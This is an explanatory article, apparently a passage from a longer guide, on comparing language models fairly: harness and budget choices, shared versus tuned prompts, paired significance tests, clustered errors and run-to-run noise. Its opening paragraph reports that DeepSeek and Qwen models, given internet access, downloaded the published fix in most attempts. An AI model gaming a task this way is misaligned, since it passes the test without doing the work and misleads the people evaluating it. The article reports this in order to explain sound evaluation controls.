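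The environment also includes whatever the agent can look up. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and turned off the connection. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor, which sells a programming tool and trains its own model, blocked access to the internet and to each project's later history. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so Opus's lead grew from 12.4 points to 19.0. Both models had the same access as each other before and after the change, so matching the environment was not enough to determine the size of the gap.

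The main danger with graders is comparing results from different dates. In its 2025 announcement of GPT-5 for developers, OpenAI replaced the usual grading model for MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation, because that model often scored answers wrongly. OpenAI used the new grader for every model in its table, so those scores can be compared with one another but not with scores from the old grader. Even a shared grader may misread one model's answers more often than another's, as described earlier.

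### Equal effort and three kinds of equal budget

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Li and colleagues requested "high" effort everywhere, but they warn that the label may not mean the same amount of thinking in every harness. Developers also define the label for their own models, without a common unit. Testers can instead equalise something measurable by limiting tokens, money or time, but different limits can favour different models.

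Suppose model A writes 50 tokens a second and costs $5 per million tokens, and model B writes 200 tokens a second and costs $20 per million.

| Limit per task | Model A can write | Model B can write |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| $1 | 200,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| 1,000 seconds | 50,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |

A gets four times as much as B under the cost limit and a quarter as much under the time limit. Even the first row is only roughly equal, because models split text into tokens differently, so one may need more tokens for the same answer.

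An equal token limit penalises models that think at length. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested four models at limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and the best model changed with the limit on all three benchmarks. At the highest limit on MATH500, GPT-OSS 20B led with 71.0%. On the problems that all four models finished within that limit, Qwen3 32B led with 86.7%. The first comparison is the relevant one for anyone who will impose that limit in practice. The second is a better measure of reasoning, but it leaves out the questions that some models didn't finish, which are probably the harder ones.

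A time limit favors faster models. In *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026), each model had 600 seconds to look for faults in text-based programs. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 53 calls per run and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 13, and the number of steps was the main influence on how well a run went. Speed depends partly on the company's computers, so the same model might do better when they are less busy. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure by how much.

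*APEX-Accounting* (2026) limits cost instead, because models differ in price and in how they split text. It ran the same tasks with caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50. Higher caps raised scores, most of all for models whose high price had left them with very few tokens, such as Claude Fable 5. At $50 the models used only 64.7% of the allowance on average, so that cap limited most of them much less than the lower caps did.

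How often a model reaches a limit does not show how much the limit lowers its score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly reached the token limit and another rarely did, but a much higher limit hardly improved the first model's success on a set of computer-security tasks. It may have been using its tokens on attempts that were not making progress.

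In other tests, a low token limit hides much of what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. AISI still caps one set of security tests at 2.5 million tokens. It accepts that this understates what models can do, because without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate its measure of task length.

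The right limit depends on the decision. A company with a fixed budget needs to compare models at equal cost, while one whose customers are waiting needs to compare them at equal time. Testers who don't know how people will use the model can report scores at several limits, as *APEX-Accounting* does. Testers can also combine limits. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives every agent the same harness and hardware, ten hours and five million tokens. Because token prices differ, an output token counts as two new input tokens, and an input token stored from an earlier step counts as a tenth of a new one.

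### One setup for everyone, or the best for each

Testers disagree about whether a fair comparison should use the same prompt and harness for both models. On SWE-bench's "bash-only" leaderboard, every model gets the same prompt and works in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop in which it can only type commands into a shell such as bash. The SWE-bench team fixes general faults and clarifies the prompt, but does not tune the setup to raise scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety also uses one simple harness for all models to make the comparison fair.

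This approach prevents testers from helping one model by working harder on its setup. It is also easier for others to repeat, provided they use the same version of mini-SWE-agent. Older releases picked commands out of the model's text, while newer ones use the model's built-in tool-calling format, and SWE-bench warns that results from the two may not be comparable.

A shared prompt can suit one model by accident, which is the case for separate setups. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with a standard prompt and four alternatives. On a medical calculation benchmark, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% with the standard prompt. With the best prompt for each, o3 Mini scored 34.7% and Claude 35.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning accounted for nearly all of Claude's gain. Of the six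 models, only o3 Mini reasoned at length without being asked, so the gap under the standard prompt mostly reflected whether a model did this by default.

Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt, but the gaps between models did not always shrink. On GPQA, o3 Mini's lead over Claude grew from 0.6 points to 4.3, and o3 Mini remained the best model on average. Once the prompt asked for reasoning, elaborate methods for improving it raised the overall average only from 66.2% to 66.3%. Asking for reasoning therefore removed most of the disadvantage of using a common prompt.

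A shared setup measures how the models compare under that setup, including any accidental fit between it and one of the models. Separate setups measure what each model can do after someone has tried to get the best out of it, so the result depends on how hard they tried. It also depends on luck if they choose the prompt by its score on the test itself, as Aali and colleagues did by taking each model's highest score. Suppose four prompts are equally good and chance typically moves each result by two points. The highest of the four will then be about two points too high on average. If testers do this for only one model, the measured gap between the models will be off by the same amount on average.

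OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) includes a comparison that is hard to judge. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and the older o3 scored 69.1%, after OpenAI left out 23 tasks that did not run reliably. GPT-5 received a short extra prompt that stressed checking its solutions thoroughly, but OpenAI reports that "the same prompt did not benefit o3."

If the prompt did not help o3, o3 would have scored at most about 69.1% with it, and the gap with both models using it would have been at least 5.8 points. In that case, the published gap is fair to o3 as far as this prompt goes. But the announcement does not give GPT-5's score without the prompt, so the gap under the plain prompt could be smaller. It also doesn't mention any search for a prompt that would help o3. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such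 as search, and found that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept the default was enough to change the rankings.

A model's best harness is not necessarily the one its developer made. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex did not give GPT its highest score on any of them. A fair search for the best harness has to try several and choose between them on tasks that are not in the final test.

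*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with seven harnesses. Choosing a harness separately for each model, instead of one for all, raised the share of new tasks that earned full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed the average score by at most 0.14 points. Using one well-chosen harness for all these models therefore made little difference to their average score, though a bad choice could greatly lower the score of one of them. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 with the OpenCode harness and 25.9 with Goose.

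A common harness also has to be updated as models improve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 the group upgraded its harness, environments and token limits and retested key models. Their scores improved significantly, so the old setup had been lowering their scores even though it was the same for all of them. Epoch AI doesn't give scores from before and after, and it changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered or whether the gaps between models changed too. Its main graph now shows only results from the new version, which stops readers from comparing scores across the upgrade.

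One compromise is to report both kinds of result. Epoch AI uses a simple common harness by default and adds some results from Claude Code and Codex, and the SWE-bench site lets readers switch between bash-only results and those of all agents. If a model leads in both, its lead probably does not depend on the setup. If it leads only with its own harness, a buyer who will use that harness can still rely on the result, but should credit it to the combination of model and harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that existing tests ranked such combinations with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 out of 1. For rankings of the models themselves, reliability was only 0.15 to 0.84, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10, because the tests covered too few harnesses.

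Reporting both helps only if the reports describe the setups. When NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge." Until practices are consistent, readers comparing two published scores have to check the harness version, budget, hardware and grader as well as the benchmark's name.

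## How shared questions make a gap easier to detect

In the earlier example with 100 questions, subtracting the two models' scores question by question cut the standard error of the gap from 7.1 points to 5.1. This pairing helps more when the two models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so a gap can be statistically significant in one comparison but not in another with the same average scores.

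### Why the error shrinks but the gap stays the same

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions, and let D be A's score minus B's score on each question. When each score is 0 or 1, D is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of D equals A's average score minus B's, because subtracting before averaging gives the same result as subtracting after. Pairing can therefore change the standard error of the estimated gap, but not the estimate itself.

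To find the variance of D, take one question and write a for the distance of A's score from A's average, and b for the distance of B's score from B's average. D then lies a − b from its own average, and

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging both sides over all the questions gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Cov(A, B) is the covariance, the average of ab. It is positive when the models tend to do better than their averages on the same questions and worse on the same questions. To get the standard error of the gap, we divide by the number of questions n and take the square root:

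standard error = √[(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n]

If the models had answered separate random sets of questions, the covariance would be zero and the formula would reduce to the ordinary one for two independent results.

The covariance reflects how far the same questions are hard for both models. If we swap an easy question for a hard one, both averages will probably fall, which is why each is uncertain on its own, but the gap between them hardly changes. Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that treating the two results as independent counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice. It allows for one model getting the hard questions and the other the easy ones, which cannot happen when both answer the same questions. Subtracting twice the covariance corrects for this.

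Random variation in each model's answers adds nothing to the covariance, because one model's luck on a question does not affect the other's. Miller concludes that pairing helps only to the extent that the models' underlying chances of success are positively correlated across questions.

### The same scores with two verdicts

Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, model A gets 720 right and model B gets 690. A leads by three percentage points. The table shows two ways those totals could arise.

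| Result on a question | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 660 | 570 |
| Only A right | 60 | 150 |
| Only B right | 30 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 250 | 160 |

The variance of A's scores is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, and that of B's is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of the gap is √[(0.2016 + 0.2139)/1,000], or 2.04 points. The z-score, which is the gap divided by its standard error, is 3/2.04, or about 1.5, so the gap is not significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a z-score above 1.96.

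For scores of 0 or 1, the covariance is the share of questions that both models get right minus the product of the two models' average scores. In case one, this is 0.66 − 0.72 × 0.69 = 0.1632. The variance of the difference falls to 0.4155 − 2 × 0.1632 = 0.0891, and the standard error falls to 0.94 points. In case two, the covariance is only 0.0732, so the standard error is 1.64 points.

| | Unpaired, either case | Paired, case one | Paired, case two |
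|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the models | not used | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.04 points | 0.94 points | 1.64 points |
| z-score | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 95% interval for A's lead | −1.0 to +7.0 | +1.1 to +4.9 | −0.2 to +6.2 |

A scores 72% and B scores 69% in both cases, but A's lead is clearly significant in case one and falls just short of significance in case two. In case one, the models disagree on 90 questions and A wins two thirds of them. In case two, they disagree on 270 and A wins 56%, which is much closer to an even split.

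The example also shows why we should not compare two models by checking whether their separate error bars overlap. A's 95% interval runs from 69.2% to 74.8%, and B's from 66.1% to 71.9%. These intervals overlap in both cases, even though A's lead in case one is more than three times its standard error.

### McNemar's test

The four counts in each case form a two-by-two table, with A right or wrong on one side and B right or wrong on the other. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the discordant questions, those that exactly one model gets right. If the models were equally good, each discordant question would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test checks whether the actual split is too uneven to be plausible under that assumption.

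Let b be the number of questions that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A McNemar statistic above 3.84, the square of 1.96, is significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 30²/90 = 10 in case one and 30²/270 = 3.3 in case two. Their square roots, 3.16 and 1.83, are almost equal to the paired z-scores. They differ slightly because McNemar's test computes the variance as if the true gap were zero.

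Questions on which the models agree are no evidence of which one is better, but they do affect the size of the gap. If one model alone is right on 60 questions and the other alone is right on 30, the evidence is equally strong on a test of 100 questions and on one of 100,000. The gap is 30 percentage points on the first test and 0.03 percentage points on the second, so a report should give the gap as well as the strength of the evidence.

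With few discordant questions, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. A repair method solves eight that plain prompting fails on, and fails on one that plain prompting solves. The chance that nine fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as eight to one, in either direction, is 20/512, or about 3.9%. This is the p-value, and it is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. The formula above gives 2.0% for the same data, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

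*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses another common remedy, a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring. In the 20-problem example, this correction gives 4.6%. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version to compare that model with Llama 3.1 8B at finding the dictionary forms of words.

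The choice between the ordinary and exact versions of McNemar's test rarely matters, but it can in a close comparison. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two small models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage. The gap was 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The ordinary version gave a p-value of 4.9% and the exact version gave 5.4%, on either side of the usual 5% cutoff. Both calculations are valid, and the evidence is best read as borderline. Testers should still choose a version before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want.

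Kotawala also tried five methods on simulated tests of 500 questions. All of them found a false difference about 5% of the time, as they should. The exact and continuity-corrected versions detected a real gap slightly less often, in 76% of trials compared with 79% for the others.

### Scores that are not simply right or wrong

Many benchmarks give partial credit. McNemar's test does not apply to them, but the paired formula works for any numerical score. With hundreds of questions, we can compare the z-score with 1.96 as before. With few questions, the standard error is uncertain, and the paired t-test accounts for this by using a cutoff above 1.96.

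Jarmak compared two setups of a coding agent on five tasks, averaging three runs per task. The average difference was 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 2.41 times its standard error. That is above the usual threshold of 1.96, but with five tasks the threshold is 2.776, so the difference was not significant.

Two other methods replace the formula with repeated calculation. The paired bootstrap makes a new list of questions, of the same length as the original, by drawing from the original at random and allowing repeats. It keeps both models' scores on each question together and recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps gives the interval.

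A paired permutation test assumes that the two models are equivalent, so either score on a question could equally have come from either model. The test swaps the two scores on a random selection of questions, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap is at least as large as the observed one. For right-or-wrong scores, this gives the same result as the exact McNemar test.

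Bootstrap and permutation tests are most useful when the final score is not an average over questions. The F-score, for example, combines the share of a model's reported items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the model found. It is calculated from counts over the whole test, so individual questions have no F-scores to put into a t-test. A bootstrap or permutation test can recalculate the F-score for each resampled or shuffled set of results.

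Some graders give only ordered grades, such as "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct". Counting partially correct answers as half right assumes that these grades are evenly spaced. The tidyverse guide to vitals, a testing package for the R programming language, instead fits a statistical model of the chance of reaching each grade, with a separate term for each question's difficulty. The guide warns that ignoring the covariance between models' scores can hide a real difference between the models.

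| Kind of score | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | McNemar's test, in its exact version when few questions are discordant |
| Numerical scores that are averaged | Paired t-test |
| A result calculated from the whole test, such as an F-score | Paired bootstrap or paired permutation test |
| Ordered grades | Ordinal regression with a term for each question |

Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap for graded scores, whereas Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling or the final score is complicated. For a plain average over many questions, the interval is nearly the same with or without bootstrapping, so the choice matters little. The bootstrap is less reliable with very few observations. Jarmak cites reinforcement-learning experiments in which a bootstrap test with fewer than ten runs gave false alarms about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

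### How much real comparisons gain

Paired tests are much older than language models, and language researchers recommended one of them, McNemar's test, before 2024. The current advice for comparing language models comes largely from Miller, who urges testers to report the gap between each pair of models with its paired standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that presented benchmarks, only 16.0% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

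If both models' scores have about the same variance V, the variance of the difference is 2V × (1 − correlation). The correlation is therefore the share of the variance that pairing removes. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's work, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. Pairing would remove 30% to 70% of the variance and shorten the error bar by 16% to 45%.

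Miller's worked example seems to understate the benefit because of an arithmetic slip. Miller assumes that each model's score has a variance of 1/12 and that the correlation is 0.5, and calculates that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. But the covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, half of the unpaired 1/6. The formula is correct, but the 1/9 reappears in Miller's example of how many questions a test needs.

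Later measurements agree with the range Anthropic reported. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one model's average, as we would expect if the two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.5. If two typical models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, the gap between them must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing and about eight points with it.

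Kotawala made 40 comparisons among five small models on four tests. The unpaired variance was between 1.33 and 5.39 times the paired variance, with a median of 2.15. Among ten models at the top of a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlations between models ranked next to each other ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

Correlations tend to be highest between similar models, so pairing is especially useful to developers who want to know whether a small change to a model has improved it. Wang compares two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference between them, while a paired one gave a z-score of 1.7, still below 1.96. The difference became clear only after averaging over several sets of answers, which reduces answer noise.

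Pairing helps little when the models fail on different questions. In case two above, it shortens the error bar by only a fifth. If A's successes were unrelated to B's, we would expect about 416 discordant questions, and pairing would not shorten the error bar.

The covariance can even be negative, as with the two models described earlier, one better at algebra and the other at writing. The paired error bar is then longer than the unpaired one, but it is still the one to report. Switching to the unpaired formula to get a shorter interval would understate how much the result depends on the mix of questions.

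### Questions that come in groups

The calculations so far treat questions as independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions, which provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in English will probably fail on it in German as well.

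A clustered standard error accounts for this. For a gap between two models, we take each question's difference D and subtract the average difference. We then add up the results within each group and square each group's total:

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of [sum within the group of (D − average D)]²)

If the differences within a group are unrelated, they tend to cancel out, and the result is close to the ordinary paired error. If they all have the same sign, the group's total is large, and the group counts as little more than one question.

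Suppose the 1,000 questions in case one come from 200 passages with five questions each. If the 90 discordant questions all come from different passages, the standard error of the gap stays at about 0.9 points. Now suppose A gets all five questions right and B gets all five wrong on 12 passages, the reverse happens on six, and the models agree on the rest. The totals are still 720 and 690, with 60 and 30 discordant questions. But the standard error rises to 2.1 points and the z-score falls from 3.2 to 1.4, because the evidence for A is now that it did better on 12 of 18 passages.

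Miller measured the effect on the average scores of Anthropic's models.

| Test | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions on one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one problem | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions on one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means DROP's roughly 9,600 questions are about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. RACE-H, another reading test, loses much less information. It has only three or four questions per passage, while DROP has about 16.

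These ratios apply to one model's average score, not to the gap between two models. If a passage is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels when we subtract their scores, so grouping may matter less for the gap. To find out, testers have to calculate the clustered error from the score differences.

A paired test can lose its advantage if it ignores how the test items are grouped. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares ways of getting a model to turn a written description into a workflow, scoring the results on 635 rules. The study rightly recommends reading the comparisons as paired, because the intervals around each separate result extend 15 to 25 points either way. Those intervals account for the grouping of rules by scenario, but the study's McNemar test treats all 635 rules as independent.

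If the 635 rules were independent, the interval could extend no more than about four points either way, so rules from the same scenario must succeed and fail together to a large extent. Unless most of that shared variation cancels between the two setups, the test overstates the evidence. The study's main result, a gain of 24.3 points for GPT-5.3-chat, may well remain significant in a clustered test, but smaller differences may not.

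The right way to group questions is not always obvious. Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's questions by their 14 subjects. The fifth-ranked model led the sixth by 1.88 points, which is about four standard errors if the questions are independent. When the questions are grouped by subject, the same lead is only about 1.6 standard errors and no longer significant, because the gap between the two models varied from subject to subject.

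Anthropic advises grouping questions by whatever units were drawn at random for the test, such as passages. By that rule, grouping by subject is right for someone who wants to know how the models would compare on other subjects, while the ordinary paired error is more appropriate for someone interested in these 14. Kotawala presents the calculation as a check on how sensitive the ranking is, which seems right.

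### Why separate averages are not enough

All these paired calculations need both models' scores on each question, because the averages alone don't determine the covariance. In the example with 720 and 690 right answers, the number of discordant questions could be as low as 30, if A solves everything that B solves, or as high as 590, if the models never fail on the same question. The z-score could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 down to 1.2. A's lead is significant by McNemar's test only if at most 234 questions are discordant, so we can't tell from the averages whether it is significant.

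A reader who has only the averages can still use the unpaired formula. Miller notes that it works even if the two models answered different random selections from the same test. When both models answered the same questions, the formula is usually too conservative, as in case one, where it fails to detect a clear difference.

Wang's rule of thumb, that the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of one model's average, will often be closer. In our example it gives a standard error of about 1.4 points and a z-score of about 2.1, so A's lead would wrongly appear significant in case two. The rule is useful for judging how seriously to take someone else's table, but not for deciding a close comparison.

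A laboratory could solve part of the problem by publishing one more number for each pair of models. Given the correlation r and the two standard errors, anyone can calculate

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

This helps only with pairs that the laboratory itself has tested. To compare a new model with an old one, outsiders need the old model's score on every question. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* comes with such scores for all 19 models in the study, so readers can check any comparison without running a model. Wang's survey of model pairs was possible because several leading benchmarks, including SWE-bench, publish results for each question.

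Question-level results also let outsiders check that the questions were the same. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a shared format and public database for test results in *Every Eval Ever*, with an optional file for individual questions. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks and matched their results, question by question, with the published records. On one benchmark, no questions matched because a change in the order of the source data had made the same selection procedure pick different examples. On another, the published record for the model Pythia contained empty answers, which had scored zero, but the model did give answers in the rerun. The averages alone would not have revealed either fault.

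Questions with the same name can still have different inputs. Jarmak found that one of two setups in a planned experiment altered the software project before the agent saw it, and the other did not. The tasks had the same labels, but subtracting the scores would not have removed a shared difficulty, so Jarmak rejected the pairing.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing results for individual questions should be the norm. It presents OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million answers from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. The paper also analyzes bAbI Task 15, a simple deduction test whose 1,000 questions ask which animal a character is afraid of. The questions fell into three groups, largely according to the correct answer, such as "sheep" or "wolf", and models that did well on some questions in a group tended to do well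 on the others. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animal it tended to name. Someone comparing two models by their average scores alone would not have known to correct for these relationships between questions.

One objection is that publishing questions and answers makes it easier for them to end up in training data. The researchers reply that openness also helps developers filter out known questions, and that testers can delay publication or restrict access. For paired comparisons, a laboratory could address the objection more simply by keeping the wording secret and publishing only what the calculations need, which is a stable label for each question, its group if it has one, and the score. Outsiders would then have to trust that the questions were sound, and without the wording they could not have explained the pattern in the bAbI test.

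The other objection is the extra work. Testers already have the individual scores because they need them to calculate the average, so they don't have to run any model again. They do have to convert the files, check them and keep them available. The researchers concede that combining results from many groups takes sustained effort. But rerunning the tests would cost far more. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their database would take hundreds of thousands of dollars in running costs alone, excluding the expensive agent tests.

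## Chance variation in the models' own answers

Testing two models on the same inputs controls for the inputs' difficulty, but each model's answers can still vary between runs, so one model can score higher by luck. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task that each model attempted three times. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. A comparison based on a single run could therefore have favored either model.

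Such swings partly average out over a long test. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses and at two temperatures on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. In one setup, the programming model DeepSWE-preview solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks in each pass. Across all the setups, the standard deviation of the score between passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points, so two passes by the same agent typically differed by about 1 to 2.5 points. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. After that, the model was building on different text and could end up with a completely different solution.

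### Two kinds of noise in the gap

The law of total variance, which splits one model's score into question noise and answer noise, applies to the gap as well. If each model answers n questions K times each,

standard error of the gap = √[(Q + (V_A + V_B)/K) / n]

Q is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success. V_A and V_B are the variances of model A's and model B's scores on a single question, averaged over the questions.

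Pairing reduces Q, the variance from the choice of questions, by cancelling the difficulty that the models share. It doesn't change V_A and V_B, the variance from chance in each model's answers. Averaging K runs per question divides V_A and V_B by K but doesn't change Q. If we only care about the questions on the test, we can leave Q out.

Wang publishes measurements of these quantities for many benchmarks. The table shows two of them, in percentage points, with one run per question.

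| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one model's average | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Question noise in that average | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Paired standard error of the gap | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Question noise in the gap | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the question noise in an unpaired gap would be √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. Pairing cuts it to 0.22 points, but the standard error of the gap is still 1.9 points, almost all of it answer noise. Such small question noise suggests the models in each pair were very similar. The figures are also not corrected for tasks that come from the same software project, and that correction might widen the intervals.

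### What Wang measured

A paired error bar applies to a pair of models, so a leaderboard generally cannot give each model its own. Wang's all-pairs method therefore calculates the noise for every pair of models on a test and plots it against their accuracy, leaving out pairs whose accuracies differ by more than five standard errors. Wang used millions of scores on individual questions from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. For MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers to each question from each model, enough to separate the two kinds of noise precisely.

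Separating the noise due to the choice of questions from the chance variation in the models' answers requires a correction when each question is run only a few times. The average of five answers still contains some chance variation, which makes the models' chances of success seem to differ more from question to question than they do. On MATH500, estimates of how much noise the choice of questions adds to the gap between the models' scores were typically off by about 70% until Wang subtracted this remaining variation.

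The first finding is the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, that the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one model's average. Wang explains it by describing how a model's chance of success varies across questions. On most tests, a language model almost always solves some questions, almost never solves others, and has middling chances on relatively few. A beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average score, fits this pattern well. Under that distribution, the variance of one model's score is p(1 − p), half of it question noise and half answer noise. In a gap between two similar models, the question noise nearly cancels and the answer noise from the two models adds up to p(1 − p), the same as the variance of one model's score.

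The rule is less accurate on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when the models are close to guessing. A model that guesses has the same chance of being right on every question, so all its noise is answer noise and pairing cannot remove any of it. Wang's data come entirely from tests that mark each answer right or wrong, so the rule may not hold for graded essays or partial credit.

The second finding is that answer noise in the gap usually exceeds question noise, at least at the temperatures of 0.7 to 1 that Wang considers more natural. Averaging over repeated runs can then make a paired comparison much more precise. The table applies averaging to the earlier HumanEval example, in which two typical models each solve about half of the problems.

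| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging each remove about half of the variance on their own. Together they leave only the question noise that the models do not share. Averaging may need only ten or so runs per question. If the unshared question noise is 1.5 points and the answer noise of a single run is 3.9 points, ten runs per question bring the standard error down to 1.9 points, so a gap of about four points would be significant.

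Wang's other main example is training curves, which plot a model's test score during training. Developers often judge a change to a model by whether its curve stays above the old one. But they test on the same questions every time, so the fluctuations in the curves reflect only chance variation in the model's answers. Suppose each of 100 test questions has a 50% chance of leaking into a model's training data, and two models can solve only the questions that leaked. If five more questions happen to leak into one model's data than into the other's, its curve will settle above the other's, though it is no better on new questions.

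The curves can still be good evidence. When Wang compared two versions of a model on SWE-bench Verified, the question noise in the gap was only about a sixth of the answer noise. Averaging each question's score over five consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) raised Wang's paired z-score from 1.7 to 3.5. The formula above gives about 3.6 for five runs, so the improvement is what we would expect from averaging out answer noise.

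A z-score of 3.5 is strong evidence that these two trained models differ, but weaker evidence that one training method is better. Chance also affects training through the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. When Wang compared models trained with different seeds, the question-answering test NQ showed significant differences more often than answer and question noise would produce, while HellaSwag showed them less often. Developers who want to recommend a training method may therefore have to train each version more than once.

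### How far repeated runs can go

Miller calculates how much repeated runs help in the earlier example, where a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the question noise is 1/12 and the answer noise is 1/6. Two runs per question halve the answer noise, which reduces the total noise by a third. Four runs reduce the total by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

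The gap between two models' scores benefits more, because pairing has already removed some of the question noise. If two such models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, Q is 1/12 and their answer noise adds up to 1/3. The table shows how much of the single-run variance remains.

| Runs per question | One model's average | Paired gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% |
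| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 44% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 20% |

Repeated runs help less on other tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, with five runs per problem at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have shortened the error bar on the median model's score by only 14%, and on the most variable model's score by 23%.

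This does not contradict Wang's finding, because Zhou and colleagues calculated these limits for one model's score and used a low temperature. Suppose two models like their median one had chances of success with a correlation of 0.8. Unlimited runs would then shorten the error bar of the gap between them by about 39%. Whether repeats are worthwhile therefore depends on how similar the models are, and a trial with two or three runs per question gives a rough answer. (How to divide a budget between repeats and new questions is a separate problem.)

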